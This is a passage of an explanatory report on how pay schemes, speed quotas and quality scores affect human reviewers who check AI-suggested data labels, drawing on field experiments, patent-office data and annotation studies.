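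The effect was larger in a factory experiment. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) offered 126 workers at Chinese electronics and clock factories a bonus for producing more. The researchers secretly hired inspectors to check each worker's output, so neither the workers nor the managers thought anyone could trace a defect to a particular person. The bonus raised hourly output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Among workers normally paid a flat wage, output rose by 29% and defects by 97%. Workers already on piece rates barely sped up, probably because they were already close to their limit, and their defects did not rise significantly.

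Piece rates don't always harm quality. *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, a field experiment at a tree-planting firm, found that piece rates raised productivity by about 20%. Hong and colleagues report that the experiment found no effect on quality, and they suggest that many studies find little harm because the workers knew their employer could see the quality of their work.

An experiment by Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013), in *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, supports that explanation. They hired students in Shenzhen to type in survey answers, first for a daily wage and then for a piece rate with fines for errors that a supervisor found. Each day, supervisors checked 10% of the workers on one shift and 50% on the other. When the piece rate began, the error rate rose from 3.54% to 3.69% on the lightly checked shift and fell from 3.54% to 3.37% on the heavily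 checked one. Output rose on both shifts. The changes in error rates are small, and the shifts also differed in time of day, with one working mornings and the other afternoons.

The fines in Shenzhen were also small, at 1.5 times the pay for the faulty share of the work. In the review example, the same multiple would mean a fine of 4.5 cents per wrong label. Even if the client audited half of all items, a reviewer who could do unaudited work instead would need to face a penalty of about $4.40 to have a financial reason to check. Fines that improve typing could therefore be far too small to make reviewers check an AI's labels.

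The experiment also gives reason for caution about hourly pay. While the students earned a daily wage, supervisors reprimanded them for errors but didn't fine them. The heavily checked shift made as many errors as the other shift and typed about 20% less.

In one experiment, piece rates improved quality. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues (2012), in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks*, hired temporary workers for two days to prepare fundraising letters. Some earned $9 an hour, and others $8 plus 20 cents per envelope. The second group worked about as fast and made fewer mistakes. The researchers' explanation is that the workers didn't know how closely the employer could monitor them, and took the piece rate as a sign that the employer could do so well. New reviewers might make the same assumption, but it seems less likely to last among reviewers who have approved thousands of items and never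 heard about a mistake.

### Doing, delegating or verifying

A recent model applies similar reasoning to work with AI. In Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI, or delegate it and verify the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. The worker's net gain from verifying is

(1 − *p*ₐ) × [(*b* + *ℓ*) *p*_w − *C*_w] × *φ*(*s*) − *C*_v(*s*)

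Here *p*ₐ is the AI's chance of being right, so 1 − *p*ₐ is its error rate. The worker gains *b* from a success and loses *ℓ* from a failure. Redoing the task costs *C*_w and succeeds with probability *p*_w. Verifying with effort *s* costs *C*_v(*s*) and finds an error with probability *φ*(*s*). As in the penalty calculation, when the AI error rate falls, the benefit of verifying falls in proportion, while its cost stays the same.

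Huang and colleagues show that workers switch abruptly between the three ways of working, so two people with almost equal skill at spotting errors may work in completely different ways. In their main example, the AI is right 65% of the time, and workers are rated from 0 to 1 on their ability to verify. A worker of middling speed at manual work starts verifying at a rating of about 0.18. If the AI were right 95% of the time and nothing else changed, the same formula would put the threshold at 1.25, which is above the top of the scale, so no worker of that speed would verify.

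A better AI can therefore make some workers' results worse. In the model, this happens to people who are efficient at manual work but poor at verifying, because they are tempted to stop doing the task themselves and hand it to the AI without checking its output. For reviewers of suggested labels, the AI has usually done the task already, so they choose only whether to verify it.

The model has been applied to little data. Huang and colleagues fit it to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays, as an illustration. The clinician got 17 fully right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14. With help, each case took 117 seconds instead of 173. One would expect this pattern from light verification, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

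### What the arithmetic leaves out

Real workers are less focused on money than a reviewer who approves everything unread. Mao and colleagues set a minimum of 5 seconds per graph, so people paid per graph could have earned nearly $24 an hour by clicking straight through, but they averaged $5.58. Unpaid volunteers had earlier found 51.8% of the dips in the same data, slightly more than any paid group, although they used a different interface. In Shenzhen, the students who found the job meaningful made fewer errors and typed more. Pride in the work can motivate checking, but if a vendor relies on it, the most conscientious reviewers will earn the least.

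The arithmetic also leaves out the fear of suspension. A three-month suspension would cost the median US data worker about $5,700. A reviewer who believed that one in 130 discovered errors led to such a suspension would expect to lose about $44 per error, enough to make checking worthwhile in the example. At a 1% AI error rate, the reviewer would have to believe the figure was one in 28. Many of Mao and colleagues' workers stopped early because they doubted the quality of their work, and some said they feared that the researchers would reject it. Rejections lower a worker's approval rating on Mechanical Turk, which many clients use to decide whom to accept.

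People may also respond less precisely to money than the formula implies. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) found that the size of a reward for good work did not by itself affect quality or effort, but workers did respond when the reward rose or fell between tasks. A reviewer might therefore react more to a sudden increase in a penalty than to its size.

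Checking is sometimes almost as quick as approving. If a badly drawn outline is obvious at a glance, a check might take 12 seconds instead of 40. With the other numbers unchanged, the careful reviewer would earn about $7.35 an hour, and the required penalty would fall from $44 to about $6.30. Most of the remaining loss in earnings comes from corrections. Once a reviewer has noticed an error, fixing it takes 60 seconds for a label that pays 3 cents, when approving labels unread for that time would earn 18 cents.

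## Speed targets and time limits

Reviewers paid by the hour lose no pay by taking longer on an item, but they may lose their job if they miss a speed target. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of US data workers had to meet "average estimated times" for their tasks. More than half of those workers said the times were often too short to do the task accurately.

### Forms of speed target

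The simplest target is a number of items per hour or per day. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes two annotation centers in India, where a researcher spent 160 hours in 2022. Some teams there checked AI output, such as automatically recognized road signs or automatically generated bills for shoppers in cashierless stores. On almost every project, annotators entered their count in a shared spreadsheet each hour. Team leaders told them to finish at least 25 items an hour and to leave for lunch only if they had met that target.

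*Whose AI Dream?* (2022) draws on interviews with 25 annotators in India, most of them on fixed salaries. One annotator's target rose from 30 images a day to 65, while people who checked other annotators' labels had to check 250. In an eight-hour day, that leaves over seven minutes to label an image and under two to check one. Teams usually had one checker for every four or five annotators, and four annotators labeling 65 images each would produce 260 a day. The company may therefore have set the checkers' quota by the number of images annotators labeled, regardless of how long a proper check takes.

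None of these annotators were paid for extra hours. Someone who stays late to meet a quota earns less per hour, so a salary with a quota can work much like per-item pay.

When work arrives irregularly, vendors often set an average handling time instead. One of the centers in *Making Data Work Count* calculated each person's average every day and colored it green or red, depending on whether it met a baseline agreed with the client. Speed then counted toward a performance score from 1 to 4, along with accuracy and "goodwill", which covered things like unplanned leave. In *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)*, Chandhiramowuli reports that a senior manager in India called six seconds the industry standard for drawing a box around an object.

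Workers may also judge their speed against their coworkers'. A contractor on Google projects told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that, during a period of layoffs, they didn't know whether they were in the middle of the pack or leading it. Such comparisons can push everyone to work faster, even if the official target stays the same.

Raters of Google's AI answers have worked under time limits on each task for several years. When Google's chatbot was still called Bard, the limits ranged from 60 seconds to several minutes, and some raters said they were guessing, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* mentions limits as short as three minutes. In the 2025 survey report, a worker who worked on Google projects through GlobalLogic and its subcontractor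 Digitive described fact-checking all day with five minutes per task.

Some software enforces the limit with a countdown. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes an AI training job where a task that ran over time went to someone else. Outlier doesn't pay for tasks that expire, which is harsher than Telus's limit on paid minutes because Telus lets the rater finish the job.

Salomons also had to install surveillance software before starting. Programs that track idle time typically record keyboard and mouse use, so a reviewer who spends a minute reading a table may look idle, while one who clicks "approve" every few seconds looks busy.

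Workers who run short of time can sometimes skip an item. In the survey, more than 60% said they had skipped or escalated tasks because the estimated times were too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Google used to encourage raters to skip specialized content they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. If a reviewer can't skip a difficult item, approving the suggested label is usually the fastest way to finish it.

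### How a quota limits checking

The invented numbers from the piece-rate example also show how much checking a quota allows. They are 10 seconds for an unread approval, an average of 42.7 seconds for a full check, a 5% AI error rate and a 90% success rate per check.

Suppose the vendor pays $15 an hour and requires 120 items an hour, or one every 30 seconds. If the reviewer checks a share *c* of the items and approves the rest unread, the average time per item is 42.7*c* + 10(1 − *c*) seconds. Setting this equal to 30 gives *c* = 20 / 32.7, or about 61%. The reviewer finds 90% of the errors in the checked items, and so catches about 55% of all errors.

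| Quota (items per hour) | Seconds per item | Share the reviewer can check | Catch rate | Correct final labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 42.9 | 100% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 36 | 80% | 72% | 98.6% |
| 120 | 30 | 61% | 55% | 97.8% |
| 150 | 24 | 43% | 39% | 96.9% |
| 200 | 18 | 24% | 22% | 96.1% |
| 360 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 95.0% |

A reviewer who can tell which suggestions look doubtful would do better than this by checking those first. Reviewers could also spend 30 seconds on every item instead of checking some fully and skipping the rest. That might catch obvious errors, but probably not those that require going through the rules.

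The table also assumes reviewers use all the time they have. Approving 120 items unread takes 20 minutes, so a reviewer could meet the quota and do nothing for the rest of the hour. A quota limits how much conscientious reviewers can check, but it doesn't make other reviewers check more.

A countdown on each item can do more harm than a quota that allows the same average time. With a quota of 60 items an hour, the careful reviewer has plenty of time, because the short items make up for the long ones. If each item instead has a 60-second countdown, the same reviewer can check every suggestion but can't correct the wrong ones, since finding an error takes 40 seconds and fixing it takes another 60. Unless the software has a quick way to reject or flag a suggestion, the reviewer can get credit for the item only by approving a label they know is wrong.

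### Patent examiners with less time

Some of the best field evidence that less time leads to more approvals comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through promotions, each of which cuts the time allowed per application by roughly 10 to 15% (*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, 2017). In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, a junior examiner at pay grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours per application, and a senior one at GS-14 gets 23.4.

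The data cover more than a million patent applications and about 9,000 examiners. Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, so the results don't simply reflect differences between lenient and strict examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners were unlikely to be getting better inventions.

| | Average | Change from GS-7 to GS-14, in percentage points | Same, adjusted for years of experience |
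|---|---|---|---|
| Applications granted | 67.8% | +18.6 | +10.3 |
| Share of rejections based on obviousness | 45.4% | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| Share of cited earlier work that the examiner supplied | 54.6% | −5.1 | −2.0 |
| US patents also granted in both Europe and Japan | 44.2% | not reported | −7.0 |

Patent examiners with less time granted more patents and appear to have searched less for earlier work. They also relied less on obviousness, the ground for rejection that takes the most time because examiners often have to combine several earlier inventions. The extra patents seem to have been weaker, since the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application, were less likely to grant the same inventions. But the measure of searching is crude because it counts only the earlier work listed in granted patents.

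Promotion changes more than the time allowance, so Frakes and Wasserman considered other explanations for the rise in grant rates. Experience doesn't explain the pattern well, because grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell again while examiners stayed at the same grade. Higher pay doesn't explain it well either, since examiners also got raises within a grade. Lighter supervision is harder to rule out, because examiners gain the authority to sign off on their own work at the two highest steps, and supervisors may informally review less closely before that. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions that brought no new authority, and obviousness rejections fell more than other kinds, which suggests a shortage of time.

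A label reviewer has to find an error before correcting a label but can approve it without finding anything. Patent examiners are in a similar position, because US law presumes that an application is valid. An examiner who can't find and explain a reason to reject it in the time available has to grant it. Examiners have to write out their reasons for rejecting an application but need almost no justification to grant one.

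The effect may not be the same size for label reviewers. Examiners are trained specialists who spend many hours on a case and turn down about a third of applications, whereas a label reviewer may see one wrong suggestion in 20. Laboratory tests of time pressure with AI advice are closer to the reviewer's task, but the patent study covers people doing their real jobs over several years.

A client would also have more trouble noticing the effect in label review. In the example, moving from full checking to a quota of 120 lowers the catch rate from 90% to 55%, but raises the share of suggestions approved only from 95.5% to about 97%. A client could easily mistake this rise for a small improvement in the AI.

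### Speed and skill

A vendor might reply that reviewers who meet a demanding quota are simply good at the job. The patent data give this some support, because they show that fast workers can also be strict. Examiners who were promoted quickly, which requires meeting workload targets with few errors, were less inclined to grant patents than those promoted slowly.

Even skilled people may do worse work when they have less time. Frakes and Wasserman's main results compare the same examiners under different time allowances, and on average they granted patents more often when their allowance shrank. But the results for the lower grades depend mostly on examiners who spent longer in those grades, so those promoted fastest may have coped better at that stage.

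Time and accuracy are only loosely related in annotation. Participants in the emissions experiment spent as long on the items they got wrong as on those they got right. In the planet-search experiment, workers paid by the minute were much slower but found only slightly more dips. Annotators can also get faster without spending less time examining each item. One annotator in *Whose AI Dream?* became much more productive after two weeks of working out the software's keyboard shortcuts, which reduced the time spent clicking.

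A slow start can lead to errors when annotators have a daily quota. In *Making Data Work Count*, a team leader expected mistakes from anyone who had matched only 30 or 40 products in the morning out of a target of 250, because that person would have to rush in the afternoon.

*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends recording the time each annotator spends per item, partly because high speed can explain poor labels. This seems most useful for spotting times too short for anyone to have checked the item, such as two seconds for a figure in an emissions table. But if one reviewer averages 35 seconds and another 45, a manager has little reason to prefer either based on the times alone.

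### Setting a target from measured checks

Vendors often measure how long a task takes before they set a target. At the Indian centers, a team worked on a sample for about an hour, and its average became the proposed rate, which the client had to approve. On one mapping project, the team arrived at 50 items an hour, but the client wanted 60 to 70. Managers had reason to agree because they hoped to win more work from the same clients. The hour-long test also didn't account for fatigue, which matters when people do the same task all day for weeks.

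*Whose AI Dream?* reports that other companies raised the target as soon as most annotators could meet it. That would be especially risky in label review, because reviewers who approve labels without checking them raise the average speed and can also lower per-item pay rates. Suppose eight members of a team check every item, at 84 an hour each, and two approve everything unchecked, at 360 an hour each. The team's average is about 139. If that becomes the quota, the eight careful reviewers can meet it only by approving some items unchecked, which will raise the average the next time it is measured.

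Clients may also expect people to speed up as the AI improves. An assistant manager at one of the centers said clients had suggested that annotators might now manage more than 100 items an hour, since the team's earlier labels had trained the algorithm. This is reasonable if the AI has taken over some of the drawing or typing, but much less so for checking. In the example, a fall in the AI error rate from 5% to 1% saves time only on corrections, and justifies raising the quota from 84 items an hour to about 88.

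A vendor could better estimate how long careful checking takes by mixing in some suggestions it knows to be wrong and timing only the reviewers who catch nearly all of them. It would need to time them over whole shifts, and separately for easy and hard kinds of item. In *Whose AI Dream?*, the target was the same for drawing boxes as for marking every object in an image pixel by pixel, which takes far longer. The target should be a pace that most careful reviewers can keep up, because many of them would miss a target set at their average pace. Applying it to the whole shift, with no countdown on single items, would leave time for corrections.

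The client may not want to pay for that pace. At $15 an hour, fully checking 1,000 labels costs about $178 in the example and catches 45 errors, or $3.95 per error. With a quota of 120 labels an hour, the same 1,000 labels cost $125, but reviewers catch only about 27 or 28 errors, at around $4.54 each. Each caught error costs more under the quota because the client is also paying for labels that reviewers approve without reading.

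If the client can spend only $125, it would do better to send a random 61% of the labels for a full check and release the rest without review. That would catch as many errors for about $109, and the client would know which labels nobody had checked.

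## Quality scores that an unread approval can pass

On many common quality scores, a reviewer who approves every AI-suggested label does about as well as one who checks every item, and sometimes better. Vendors often combine a speed target with a quality score, which should in principle catch reviewers who rush. One way to test a score is to calculate what a reviewer would get by approving everything.

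### Audit scores

An audit score is the share of a reviewer's sampled decisions that a second checker marks as correct. Suppose the AI's suggestions are wrong on 50 items out of 1,000 and the auditor always knows the right answer. A reviewer who approves every suggestion scores 95.0%. A careful reviewer who corrects 45 of the errors but wrongly changes 5% of the 950 correct suggestions scores about 94.8%. If the vendor requires 95%, the reviewer who approves everything passes and the careful one fails.

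| | Approve-all reviewer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions corrected | 0 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Right suggestions changed | 0 of 950 | about 48 of 950 |
| Audit score | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 90% |
| Overcorrection rate | 0% | 5% |

The audit score correctly shows that the careful reviewer's labels contain slightly more errors. But it doesn't show that the approve-all reviewer has contributed nothing, while the careful reviewer finds nearly all of the AI's mistakes and has one specific fault, which clearer rules might fix. The vendor can see this only if it calculates the catch rate and the overcorrection rate separately.

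With *o* as the overcorrection rate, a careful reviewer outscores an approve-all reviewer only when

*pq* > (1 − *p*)*o*

In the example, *o* has to be below 4.7%, or below 0.9% if the AI error rate falls to 1%. As the AI improves, an audit score depends more on leaving correct labels alone and less on finding errors.

If the vendor wants a single number, it can average the catch rate with the share of correct suggestions the reviewer left unchanged. The careful reviewer then scores 92.5%, while the approve-all reviewer scores 50%, as would someone who changed every label.

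An ordinary audit contains too few wrong suggestions to measure one reviewer's catch rate reliably. A random sample of 100 items would include about five. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would catch all five about 8% of the time, and one or none about 9% of the time. For a reliable measure, the vendor has to audit far more items or choose ones where the suggestion is more likely to be wrong, such as those a second AI labels differently. Selecting items by disagreement misses errors that both AIs make.

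### Auditors who see the suggestion

The example assumed an auditor who is never wrong. An auditor who sees the AI's suggestion first may miss the same errors as the reviewer. If the auditor misses 40% of the wrong labels that reviewers approve, the score of the reviewer who approves everything rises to 97%. The careful reviewer scores about 95% if the auditor accepts every correct change, and about 93% if the auditor wrongly prefers the AI's label for 40% of them.

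*LLM_annotate* (2026) describes a tool that has an AI label the actions and traits of fictional characters, then shows a person randomly chosen labels next to the text. A researcher rated 95 out of 100 labels as completely correct. According to the paper, this check doesn't cover actions that the AI missed. If a vendor audited reviewers this way, someone who approved an incomplete list would get full marks as long as every label on it was correct.

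Auditors could instead label each item themselves before they see anyone else's answer. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset of speaker attributes, used this order for annotators, who saw the AI's labels only after making their own first judgment. Showing the AI's labels afterwards was still useful. In an earlier round of routine annotation, people had rarely applied a wrong label but had often missed about half of the cases where a label belonged, and the AI found some of those.

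Blind auditing costs more because the auditor has to do the whole task. A vendor could limit the cost by auditing a smaller sample blind, but that sample would contain even fewer wrong suggestions.

### Known-answer items

Clients can also mix in items whose right answers they already know. A reviewer who approves everything will score the percentage of these items that carry a right suggestion. That is about 95% again if the client draws the items at random from ordinary work, but 50% if half of them carry a wrong suggestion. The client can set this share by planting errors, and Yin and colleagues propose tying the planted errors to pay.

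A known-answer test works badly when all the answers are the same. For *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), annotators without AI help judged whether texts were inappropriate. Each set of 50 included 10 that the researchers strongly expected people to call inappropriate, and annotators had to do so more than 95% of the time. Someone who called every text inappropriate would have scored 100%. As a second safeguard, two people labeled each text and a third settled disagreements. If a vendor tested reviewers only on items where the AI's suggestion was correct, a reviewer who approved everything would also get a perfect score, and a second reviewer who did the same would never disagree with the first.

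### Edits and disputes

A vendor could also track how often reviewers edit suggestions, or how often someone disputes their decisions. A reviewer who approves everything makes no edits and faces few disputes, because a dispute starts only when someone notices a mistake. A vendor that treats low numbers as good would rate that reviewer highly.

Requiring a minimum number of edits would be worse. A reviewer could meet a 5% target by changing 50 of 1,000 labels at random, which would fix two or three errors and make about 48 correct labels wrong. The edit rate is more useful for deciding whose work to audit. The careful reviewer in the example edits about 9% of items, so someone who edits none out of 1,000 is worth auditing.

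The penalties for different mistakes also matter. *When does a Strike happen?*, a help page from the annotation vendor KayaTasks, rates badly drawn boundaries as "critically high" severity and likely to lead to a strike, a formal warning. It rates a missing annotation as low severity, leading only to further investigation. Under such rules, a reviewer risks more by redrawing an outline badly than by approving an image in which the AI overlooked an object. The company also considers how many mistakes a person made and may interview the annotator in unclear cases. It compares the person's work with that of other annotators too, but this can miss errors when they have all seen the same suggestions.

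### Agreement between reviewers

Agreement is useful evidence when people label independently, because two people who haven't seen each other's answers are unlikely to keep making the same mistake. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But it doesn't correct for agreement that arises because both people saw the same suggestion.

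Two approve-all reviewers always agree. If the labels are yes or no, two careful reviewers like the one in the example, making mistakes independently, agree on 90.1% of items, while a careful reviewer and an approve-all reviewer agree on 90.8%. An approve-all reviewer on a careful team would therefore agree with colleagues slightly more often than those colleagues agree with one another.

This result depends on the overcorrection rate. If the careful reviewers changed only 1% of correct suggestions, they would agree with one another on 97.2% of items and with the reviewer who approves everything on 94.6%. Agreement can therefore reveal unread approvals only if most of the team checks the suggestions and rarely changes a correct one.

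Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured how far a shared suggestion pulls people together in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, an experiment with 410 crowdworkers (the published abstract gives 350). The workers read quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and marked which of 20 themes applied, such as "Employers" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labeled each of 200 quotes under each of four conditions:

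- no suggestions
- a list of GPT-4's labels under the heading "Suggested tags"
- the same list with a note that it came from AI
- GPT-4's labels already highlighted on the screen

The researchers also repeated the plain list with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
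| GPT-4 labels that at least 3 of 5 people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4 labels that at least 4 of 5 people chose | 24% | 56–65% |
| GPT-4 labels that all 5 people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain list) |

The suggestions didn't make anyone faster, though part of the extra time may come from an additional question about how helpful the suggestions were. These workers don't seem to have approved the suggestions unread, but their answers still moved strongly toward the model's, and they reported more confidence in their work. The researchers note that people under a different pay structure might approve suggestions more quickly.

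The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that the model found. The researchers calculated it using the majority vote of the five people as the answer key. GPT-4's average score rose by 0.32 when the answer key came from people who had seen its labels, although the labels were the same. Llama's rose by 0.35 in the equivalent test. GPT-4's largest increase was 0.56, from 0.20 to 0.76, on "Health Education & Support". Its score on "Discussion of post-pandemic future" was already 0.81 and didn't change.

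The suggestions could also change the conclusion of someone using the labels to study public opinion. The majority found 19 quotes in which people said they based health decisions on data when it had GPT-4's list, compared with 4 without suggestions.

The experiment doesn't prove that the suggestions made the labels worse, since the themes are open to interpretation and GPT-4 may have pointed out some that people had overlooked. The increases in agreement and F1 score don't show whether the labels improved, because both would rise whether the suggestions were good or bad. The test questions built into the task didn't reveal the shift either. Workers failed 11.6% of them overall, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't.

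The same annotators can label differently once they see AI suggestions. In *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had annotators label social media comments about the housing market in two rounds, first without AI and then by editing an AI's labels. The annotators marked how concerned each comment was and what it said made housing more or less affordable. Agreement was much higher in the second round, and the mix of labels changed significantly. The AI's own labels showed no similar change between rounds, so differences in the comments probably don't explain the results. Practice could explain some of the added agreement, since the annotators had already done one round before they saw suggestions.

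Experts are susceptible to AI suggestions too. In an early study, *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to assign topics to interviews about AI policy in India. GPT-4's suggestions raised the experts' speed from 96 words a minute to 225. GPT-4's own topics were 44% correct when judged against labels that experts had made without help, but 71% correct when judged against labels made with its help.

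A warning may do little to prevent this. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) gave six analysts school improvement plans to label and sometimes explicitly told them to be skeptical of the AI's suggestions.

| | No suggestions | Suggestions | Suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 55% | 73% | 71% |
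| Agreement between analysts (kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words read per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

With only six analysts, the small differences between the last two columns could be chance. But the analysts didn't slow down when someone told them to be careful.

Annotators can also agree more with one another without moving much toward the AI's labels. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo had 18 people mark events in ambiguous videos. With AI suggestions, they were 23% faster and more consistent with one another, while their labels matched a human consensus about as well as before. The AI seems mainly to have helped them mark the start and end of events at the same points. Where suggestions standardize details like these, the extra agreement may be a real benefit. The researchers could distinguish this from movement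 toward the AI because they compared the results with labels made without it, so a vendor also needs some unassisted labels to interpret its agreement scores.

### Penalties for correct dissent

Agreement scores also affect whose work the client keeps. For *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a dataset about how long activities last, researchers recruited crowdworkers whose past clients had accepted over 95% of their work, and required them to spend at least 5 seconds on each task. The researchers then repeatedly removed the worker with the lowest estimated competence, along with all of that worker's answers, until the rest agreed well enough. People and AI models labeled separately there, but if a vendor used the same filters on people reviewing AI suggestions, a reviewer who approved everything could probably pass by waiting 5 seconds before each click.

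Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested filters meant to remove spammers on two datasets with known spammers, people whose work had failed the original quality checks. One dataset had 123 annotators rating harmful language, 19 of them spammers, and the other had 207 survey respondents, 40 of them spammers. The filters often missed the spammers and removed honest people who disagreed with the majority. Most were also bad at detecting simulated spammers who always gave the most common answer.

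An approve-all reviewer would probably be even harder to detect, because the AI's answers vary from item to item and are mostly right. However, both datasets record opinions, so disagreement in them is often legitimate. On tasks with clear right answers, an annotator who often disagrees with colleagues working independently is more likely to be wrong.

Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) treat answers that differ from the majority as incorrect, and propose saving money by canceling assignments that are likely to produce one. This makes sense if the majority has looked at the item. But if three of five reviewers approve every suggestion unread, the majority answer is always the AI's. A careful reviewer from the earlier example would then score 90.8% for agreement with the majority, while the three who never looked would score 100%. Almost half of the answers counted as the careful reviewer's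 mistakes would be AI errors that the reviewer had correctly caught.

Workers notice such penalties. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on annotation and reports that annotators who depart from instructions can lose payment and face platform-wide penalties. It concludes that clients produce consensus partly "through the refusal to pay for dissent". The paper is mainly concerned with subjective work, where people from different backgrounds may reasonably disagree, but a reviewer who is right about a plain error faces the same pressure.

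Clients may not have tested whether their measures of quality work. In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 people who commission data work. They found that the requirements and tests these clients use to select good workers are often punitive, and argue that they don't reliably measure what they are supposed to.

Checking disputed items before penalizing annotators is a simple way to protect those who are correcting the AI. For *Auto-Features* (2026), a dataset of car advertisements, researchers compared the work of 44 annotators with an AI's labels and found two who agreed with it poorly. They removed the two only after reading every affected record and confirming that both had misunderstood the task. One had linked the word "Alarm" to a power socket and a steering wheel. Low agreement alone could equally have meant that the annotators were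 correcting the AI. A reviewer who approved all of the same AI's labels would have agreed with it perfectly and attracted no attention.

### Paying for agreement with peers

Some proposed schemes pay reviewers for agreement because the client doesn't know the right answers. The simplest, output agreement, pays a reviewer for matching a randomly chosen peer. Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, pays according to how well a person's report predicts a peer's. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that honest reporting is then an equilibrium under certain assumptions, meaning that a person who reports dishonestly earns less if everyone else is honest. But there are other equilibria, including some where nobody reports anything informative and everyone earns at least as much as they would by all being honest.

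Reviewers who don't communicate would normally struggle to settle on the same answer without checking the item. When every item comes with a suggested label, they can all simply approve it.

Later schemes try to remove the reward for lazy answers. One, correlated agreement, adds points when two people match on the same item and subtracts points when their answers to different items match. Someone who always answers "no" gains nothing, since they match as often on different items as on the same one. Copying an AI still earns points, because its answers change with the item. If half of the AI's labels are "yes", two reviewers who approve every label match on 100% of shared items and 50% of different ones, so they score 50 points, compared with only about 40 for two careful reviewers from the earlier example.

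*Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) describes a broader approach in which the average payment equals the mutual information between two people's reports, or how much one reveals about the other. If two reviewers both copy the AI's label, each report reveals everything about the other, so this approach also needs a correction when reviewers see the same suggestions.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a score that compares two people only on items that an AI gave the same label. The score is how often their labels match on the same item minus how often they match on different items. Reviewers who approve every label match 100% of the time in both cases, so they score zero. Two careful reviewers match 90.1% of the time on the same item and 83.2% on different items, for a score of 6.9 points, because they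 tend to disagree with the AI on the same items, mostly those it labeled wrong.

With yes-or-no labels and independent mistakes, the expected score for two equally good reviewers is

2*p*(1 − *p*)(*q* − *o*)²

The formula gives zero for anyone who never changes a label, and also for anyone who changes labels at random, because *q* and *o* are then equal.

Zhang and colleagues designed the score to find workers who secretly use AI, so the client has to guess which model they used. In their tests, much of the copying often went undetected when the score was conditioned on the wrong model. A client who supplies the suggestions knows what the reviewers saw and doesn't have to guess, unless the reviewers also consult another AI.

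Zhang and colleagues tested the score on real crowdworker labels after replacing some of the workers with simulated cheaters. Some cheaters copied GPT-4, some answered at random, and some mostly gave the most common answer. The table shows how often each method ranked a real worker above a cheater, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| | Output agreement | Correlated agreement | Conditioned on the AI's labels |
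|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 65% | 70% | 85% |
| Hateful comments | 66% | 84% | 85% |
| Offensive comments | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic comments | 60% | 89% | 91% |

Conditioning on the AI's labels helped a great deal on the chatbot comparisons and only slightly on the comments. The test shows that the score can identify people who copy everything. It doesn't show that paying reviewers by the score would make them check more, because nobody in the experiment was paid that way. The real workers also labeled without seeing suggestions, so the results don't show how well the score would work on people who read the item but lean toward the AI's suggestion.

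A vendor can use the same idea without changing anyone's pay. It can calculate kappa on the reviewers' decisions to approve or change each suggested label, instead of on the final labels. Two careful reviewers from the example would get about 0.41, and a reviewer who approves everything would get 0 when compared with either of them.

*Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) proposes replacing the peer with repeated attempts at the same task. That alone wouldn't expose a reviewer who approves everything, because they would give the same answer each time the same suggestion appeared. The client would still have to discount any agreement between attempts that comes from the suggestion.

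Conditioning on the suggestion becomes less effective as the AI improves. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the careful pair's score drops from 6.9 points to 1.4, and the vendor needs many more shared items to distinguish it from zero. The score also depends on the peer. A careful reviewer paired with one who approves everything gets zero, however many errors they catch. If most of the team approves suggestions without reading them, the client would have to find some reviewers it trusts and compare everyone else with them.

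## Content moderators under quotas and accuracy scores

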